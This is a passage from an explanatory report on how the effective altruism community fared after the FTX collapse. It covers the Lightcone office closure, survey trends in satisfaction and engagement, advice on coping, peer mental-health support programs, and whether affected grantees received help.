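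In the same list, Habryka suggested a less flattering explanation. His social world was becoming more professional and losing things he had liked, and he noted that people in that position often invent elaborate reasons for preferring the old ways. He also felt threatened by the growing expectation that AI safety researchers have advanced machine learning skills. These possible motives make the closure weaker evidence about FTX, since he might have become disillusioned anyway, only more slowly. They don't refute his arguments, some of which are about AI companies and would hold whatever his mood was.

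Pace also had practical reasons. Running two sites took a lot of time, and the people in the offices hadn't invested in one another as much as he had hoped. He also thought more newcomers were there for interesting, well-paid jobs. One person he interviewed often couldn't tell whether a newcomer was curious about some research or trying to figure out how to get rewarded. Lightcone had been admitting people largely based on their standing in the community, including whether they had major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX, and Pace no longer trusted that standing to mean much.

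Money may have played some part. *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* lists the Future Fund among Lightcone's main funders in 2022. But neither Habryka nor Pace said that Lightcone couldn't afford the offices, and Lightcone kept developing a much more expensive property nearby.

Some of the people who had used the offices regretted the closure. One former MATS participant said they had learned more than three times as fast around other researchers there. Another commenter asked what the closure would achieve, since the organizations in the building had quickly raised money for a new office from the same pool of funders. A third didn't see why the community's influence on the founding of OpenAI, years earlier, was a reason to close an office in 2023. Lightcone could also have kept the offices and chosen their members more carefully. The reply was that the offices were meant to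 serve the EA community, and Lightcone couldn't decide on its own who belonged to it.

People also disagreed about how many AI safety researchers were mainly trying to make the field look legitimate. One commenter guessed 10–20%. Habryka put all of DeepMind's safety work in that category, and a researcher there answered with a list of technical projects. They meant partly different things by making the field look legitimate. Persuading colleagues at an AI company that the risks are real can be a sensible goal, and it is different from pretending to do research.

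In *Navigating an ecosystem that might or might not be bad*, a conversation from September 2023, Habryka said his thinking had changed a lot since the closure. Lightcone turned the nearby property, a former hotel, into a conference venue called Lighthaven. When a reader asked how this differed from the old offices, the team answered that Lighthaven charges for most things, mainly hosts events and gives permanent space to only 10 to 20 people, including Lightcone's own staff. The team still believed in bringing people together in person but wanted to choose whom they supported.

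### Did trust recover?

Satisfaction seems to have recovered from its low point, although the surveys drew on somewhat different groups of people.

| Survey | Average satisfaction (out of 10) |
| --- | --- |
| 2020 | 7.26 |
| 2022, all respondents | 7.16 |
| 2022, after the collapse | 6.95 or 6.99, depending on the write-up |
| December 2023 | 6.77 |
| 2024 | 7.11 |

Average satisfaction can rise because new people join EA and unhappy ones leave, so the 2024 average doesn't show that the people who lost trust in 2022 regained it. Respondents who joined in 2024 gave an average of 7.55, compared with 6.25 for those who joined before 2010. Newcomers were also more satisfied than veterans before FTX collapsed. The 2024 community results cover satisfaction, mental health and whether people expected to stay, but not trust in leaders.

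Engagement with CEA's programs also grew by 20–25% in 2025, after two years of moderate decline, according to *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026). Attendance at EA Global, its main conference series, rose from 2,294 to 2,943. The number of people logging in to the EA Forum, where much of the argument about FTX had taken place, rose by only 1%. CEA had made growth a priority that year and put more work into outreach, so the increase is weak evidence about trust in its leaders.

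New giving pledges rose by 24% in 2025, according to Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*. Klijnstra puts the total at 1,080, almost double the 2023 figure but probably still a little below the yearly average for 2020–2022.

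## What advice and support were offered, and did they help?

Most of the advice and free support appeared on the EA Forum within two weeks of the collapse. Readers thanked the people who offered it, but nobody measured whether it helped the people hurt by the crisis. The best later data come from a peer support program that mostly dealt with other problems, such as procrastination. At least one grantee said they never received any help.

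### Advice on coping

Michelle Hutchinson, an early member of Giving What We Can, gave the fullest advice. In *Some feelings, and what's keeping me going*, written on 19 November 2022, she compared the shock to her grief after a late-term stillbirth. While grieving, her emotions had changed from hour to hour and she couldn't predict what would upset her, so she tried things out, such as going to a social event to see how it felt before committing to a whole evening.

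She had also started therapy, meditation and an app for cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. She treated these as tasks to do immediately, whether or not she wanted to, because she had the least patience for choosing and setting up an app when she felt worst. She recommended talking with friends about which parts of the situation hurt most and whether they could be seen differently. She also thought people should let themselves enjoy things, even if everyone around them was sad.

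She advised people helping a friend to forgive them for being curt or canceling late, and to keep writing even if they don't reply, though some people find unanswered messages stressful. She was trying to sleep enough and see her family while working fast on everything the crisis had added to her job. She was also putting off some of her grief, because she couldn't think about the people and animals the money might have helped without crying, and "the more I'm crying, the less I'm helping." That can work for a week or two, but the emergency lasted much longer for some people, including Max Dalton, who had three months of it before he resigned from CEA.

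In *For the mental health of those affected by the FTX crisis*, the therapist Damon Sasi suggested a phrase for keeping losses in proportion. It begins with a reassurance that the person will be okay, continues "I'm not dead, in the hospital, or in jail," and lists health, family and friends as things they still have. He came up with it after a much worse crisis of his own, and some of his clients had found it useful. He knew it wouldn't fit everyone, since some people might have needed the lost money for medical treatment, had few people to turn to, or lost friends over the crisis. The phrase probably works best for someone who has lost money or a project and little else. The anonymous grantee who became severely depressed had lost most of what it lists.

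Another forum user, who offered free conversations but wasn't a therapist, warned people not to criticize themselves for failing to move on and be productive. Self-criticism can bring a burst of energy, but over time it tends to worsen anxiety and get in the way of people's goals.

Under a summary of the FTX news by a forum user called Nathan, a commenter called Peter told most readers to ignore the story for at least two weeks and "get back to work." He saw it as a chance to practice ignoring news they couldn't act on. One reader replied that the collapse could badly damage EA's reputation and that its leaders needed a plan quickly. Peter said he had been telling key people the same thing. Someone at Lightcone said they had several very large expenses coming up and would make substantially worse choices if they ignored the news. Peter then stressed that he had only meant most readers. He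 thought one person at each major organization should follow events and keep colleagues informed.

This was good advice for people who had nothing at stake and kept checking for updates, but it was risky for grantees like the Cambridge student, who had little time to find other funding.

*My takes on the FTX situation will mostly be cold, not hot* argues for waiting weeks or months before drawing conclusions, since early reactions are often emotional and tend to overcorrect. Before Bankman-Fried's trial, which was due to start in October 2023 on the day a book about FTX came out, Ben West of CEA suggested that people decide in advance how they would deal with the coverage. In *Why I'm still going out to bat for the EA movement post-FTX* (2023), Gemma, an accountant who organizes EA groups in London, wrote that she was glad of the warning.

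### Organized help

CEA's community health team invited anyone affected to get in touch through a form, and other CEA staff helped reply. The team could mostly only listen, because there was a lot it didn't know or might not be able to discuss. One commenter thought the most useful support would be finding out whether people with approved grants would be paid.

The Mental Health Navigator, a directory of mental health services for people in EA, set up a support network with Rethink Wellbeing, a new nonprofit. Their *Effective Peer Support Network in FTX crisis (Update)* (2022) describes a public table of coaches, therapists and other experienced people anyone could contact for free. People could also use a Slack workspace to talk to one another or, under a nickname, to a trained helper. The organizers asked volunteers for at least an hour over the next few weeks. They warned that the network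 wasn't an emergency service and listed crisis lines.

Rethink Wellbeing was a few days away from receiving FTX money when FTX collapsed. It then needed $25,000 to $32,500 to offer simple support groups to people affected by the crisis. About 300 people had already signed up for its groups, but mainly in response to *Grow your Mental Resilience to Grow your Impact HERE* (2022), which came out a month before the collapse and promised help with productivity, careers and personal goals. The sign-ups therefore show that many people in EA wanted peer support, but they don't show that the collapse was the reason.

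Donors replaced the lost money, and Rethink Wellbeing's first groups met that winter. Its *Overview* gives results for 15 participants in four groups, which met for five weeks and worked on procrastination, perfectionism, living by one's values and inner conflict. The participants' average wellbeing improved, and all rated the program good or excellent. But they were only about one in 20 of those who had signed up, and none of the four themes was specific to FTX.

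A longer program followed in 2023. Rethink Wellbeing reported that 42 participants gained about nine productive hours a week. Roughly half of that was extra time worked, and the rest was the participants' own estimate of how much more productive they had become. It also reported that their life satisfaction rose by about one point on a ten-point scale and that their symptoms, including depression and anxiety, fell by 16–28%. Only three people dropped out.

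These numbers are encouraging, but the program had no comparison group, and Rethink Wellbeing acknowledged that something else might have caused the improvement. People often seek help when they feel unusually bad, and many would feel better three months later anyway, especially after a single shock like the collapse of FTX.

Rethink Wellbeing planned a randomized trial with about 150 people for 2024. *How the CBT Lab amplifies effective altruists' impact* (2024) says that around 150 people joined Rethink Wellbeing's programs that year, including employees of the AI Safety Institute, a government body. Their participation is one of the few signs that the help reached people working on AI safety. In one program, 85% of participants were mostly or very satisfied, but this doesn't show that the program improved their mental health.

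The program was still running in December 2025, when *Deliver mental-health outcomes similar to 1:1 psychotherapy* (carysj and Rengin, 2025) offered it to universities. When a reader asked about the comparison with 1:1 psychotherapy in 2023, Rethink Wellbeing relied on typical results from other therapy studies, which are much weaker evidence than a trial directly comparing the two.

Rethink Wellbeing also advertised that giving CBT to one effective altruist might save up to two lives a year through their extra work and possible donations. A commenter worried that participants would feel obliged to become more productive. The program's manager had answered a similar concern by saying that some people in EA don't feel they deserve to look after themselves for their own sake, so the program appealed to productivity to attract them. It then worked on their belief that they had to be productive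 to be worthy. This approach may well bring in people who would otherwise refuse help. But if Logan Strohl is right that people burn out by neglecting everything except the values they think they should have, the advertising encourages the habit the program is meant to break.

### Staying or stepping back

Hutchinson carried on in large part because of the people around her. She had read Peter Singer, a philosopher who influenced EA, at secondary school, but did little about it because nobody else seemed to. That changed five years later, when she met people who were thinking seriously about how to help others. When Giving What We Can first got media attention, around 2009, critics said its members would think differently in their thirties. She now had a house and a child and still wanted to make the world better. She didn't want one terrible event to make her lose faith in people too broadly.

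*Wrong lessons from the FTX catastrophe* warned readers against overreacting, and especially against giving much weight to people who had long disliked EA. One commenter agreed, saying that being fooled by a bad actor doesn't necessarily mean an organization has a deeper problem. Another disagreed, citing Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence. If the critics' view of EA made such a crisis more likely than EA's own view did, then the crisis was evidence for the critics, even if they were hostile or arguing in bad faith. The same commenter conceded that some critics had made their old predictions sound more precise than they were. The Bayesian argument is sound, but how far anyone should change their mind depends on how clear the warnings had been, and the commenters couldn't agree on that.

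*Thoughts on EA, post-FTX*, drafted in February 2023, argues for stepping back from the EA movement. Its writer still valued EA's goals and had friends in the movement, but had lost all enthusiasm for it and said that good people were leaving, disillusioned or burned out. The post estimates that 200 to 800 people in EA "lost big" on FTX, through lost jobs, lost savings or embarrassment. It proposes that EA become more professional and less like a community, partly because members had trusted Bankman-Fried as one of their own. The writer also expects people to promote causes such as AI safety directly, but warns that an AI safety community founded by effective altruists could develop many of the same problems, since fear of human extinction can also seem to justify reckless behavior.

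A researcher who worked on the community surveys replied that he had seen little evidence of large numbers leaving, and suggested asking members how many people they knew who had left. Another commenter said that imagined alternatives to EA look better mostly because they aren't real, and that the animal rights movement was worse before EA influenced it.

Gemma still promoted EA at her accounting firm, despite a lot of anger and embarrassment, because she thought nothing better existed. But she deferred less to people she respected and was careful not to make EA her whole personality. Many of her friends didn't care about EA, and she was glad she had worked in an ordinary corporate job first. A few people she knew, all women, had stepped back from community building that year, which she thought was fair.

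This is probably the best advice for mental health, because it's good for a person whether or not EA deserves their loyalty. But it's hard to follow in a crisis. Someone who has just lost their income in a new city, where all their friends are in EA, can't build a second social life in a month. In *Positive effects of EA on mental health*, CEA later advised that people who are struggling may ask for support, change roles or step back, even if those around them are thriving.

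### Did the community look after its own?

In September 2023, a reader of *From Passion to Depression and Pessimism* asked its anonymous writer what the community could do to help. The writer had moved back to their home country and felt "ghosted" after all the promises of help. They wanted help with the cost of therapy and free mentoring to start again as a freelancer. One person suggested making friends outside EA and offered to talk, but couldn't offer money.

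Another commenter had belonged to a community where a scam cost a few hundred people at least $500 each and left them stranded in Las Vegas. Within hours, hundreds of other members were raising money to get them home. The commenter was disappointed that only Nonlinear, with its emergency grants, had tried something similar after FTX. Someone replied that EA would also have rescued people stuck at a conference, and pointed to the support it had offered through CEA's offer to talk, the peer network and a job-matching service. The comparison is a bit unfair to EA, because FTX's grantees were scattered around the world and many had lost far more than $500.

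But everything on that list required grantees to ask for help, and Hutchinson had found help hardest to arrange when she most needed it. The person who listed the services suggested that somebody could have contacted every grantee. At half an hour each, calling the recipients of all 262 grants that the Future Fund had made by June 2022 would have taken about 130 hours, or a little over three weeks of one person's time. Finding them all might have been harder, because the fund's staff had resigned and it had made more grants since June.

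Some complaints weren't about FTX. One person had lost a different job and never heard again from colleagues who had been friendly. Another, who had recovered from burnout years earlier, used to fear that nobody would spend much time on them if they stopped having an impact. The commenter with the Las Vegas story concluded that EA was better understood as a scientific discipline than as a community, since nobody expects computer scientists to rescue one another. Someone replied that academic disciplines don't expect the same personal sacrifices for the greater good. That is a strong point about a movement that has encouraged people to leave secure jobs and move to another city.

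Counseling also couldn't replace lost money. When someone proposed in November 2022 that EA extend its support to FTX's customers, another commenter imagined the customers saying they needed their savings back, not mental health help. A grantee who couldn't pay rent might also have needed money more than counseling.

For some people, though, cost limited access to therapy. *2023 EA Mental Health and Productivity Survey Results* (Jennings, Grossmann and Farkas, 2023) found that 26% of respondents were getting the support they needed and 60% were only partly getting it. The survey drew heavily on people already interested in mental health, so these shares don't apply to EA as a whole. 90% said they would be less likely to use anything that cost more than $100 a month, and 93% didn't need a therapist who knew about EA. Paying for people's ordinary therapy might therefore have helped more than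 finding therapists who knew about EA. One commenter proposed a fund to cover the cost.

The same thread included a call to review how the community had responded. Rethink Priorities' December 2022 survey had found more approval than disapproval of the response in general, but it hadn't asked about support for grantees. *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV*, by a former board member of Effective Ventures, describes the organization's investigation after FTX as narrow, so the investigation probably didn't cover how grantees had fared. Without a review of the community's response, it's hard to tell how many grantees had also waited for someone to get in touch.
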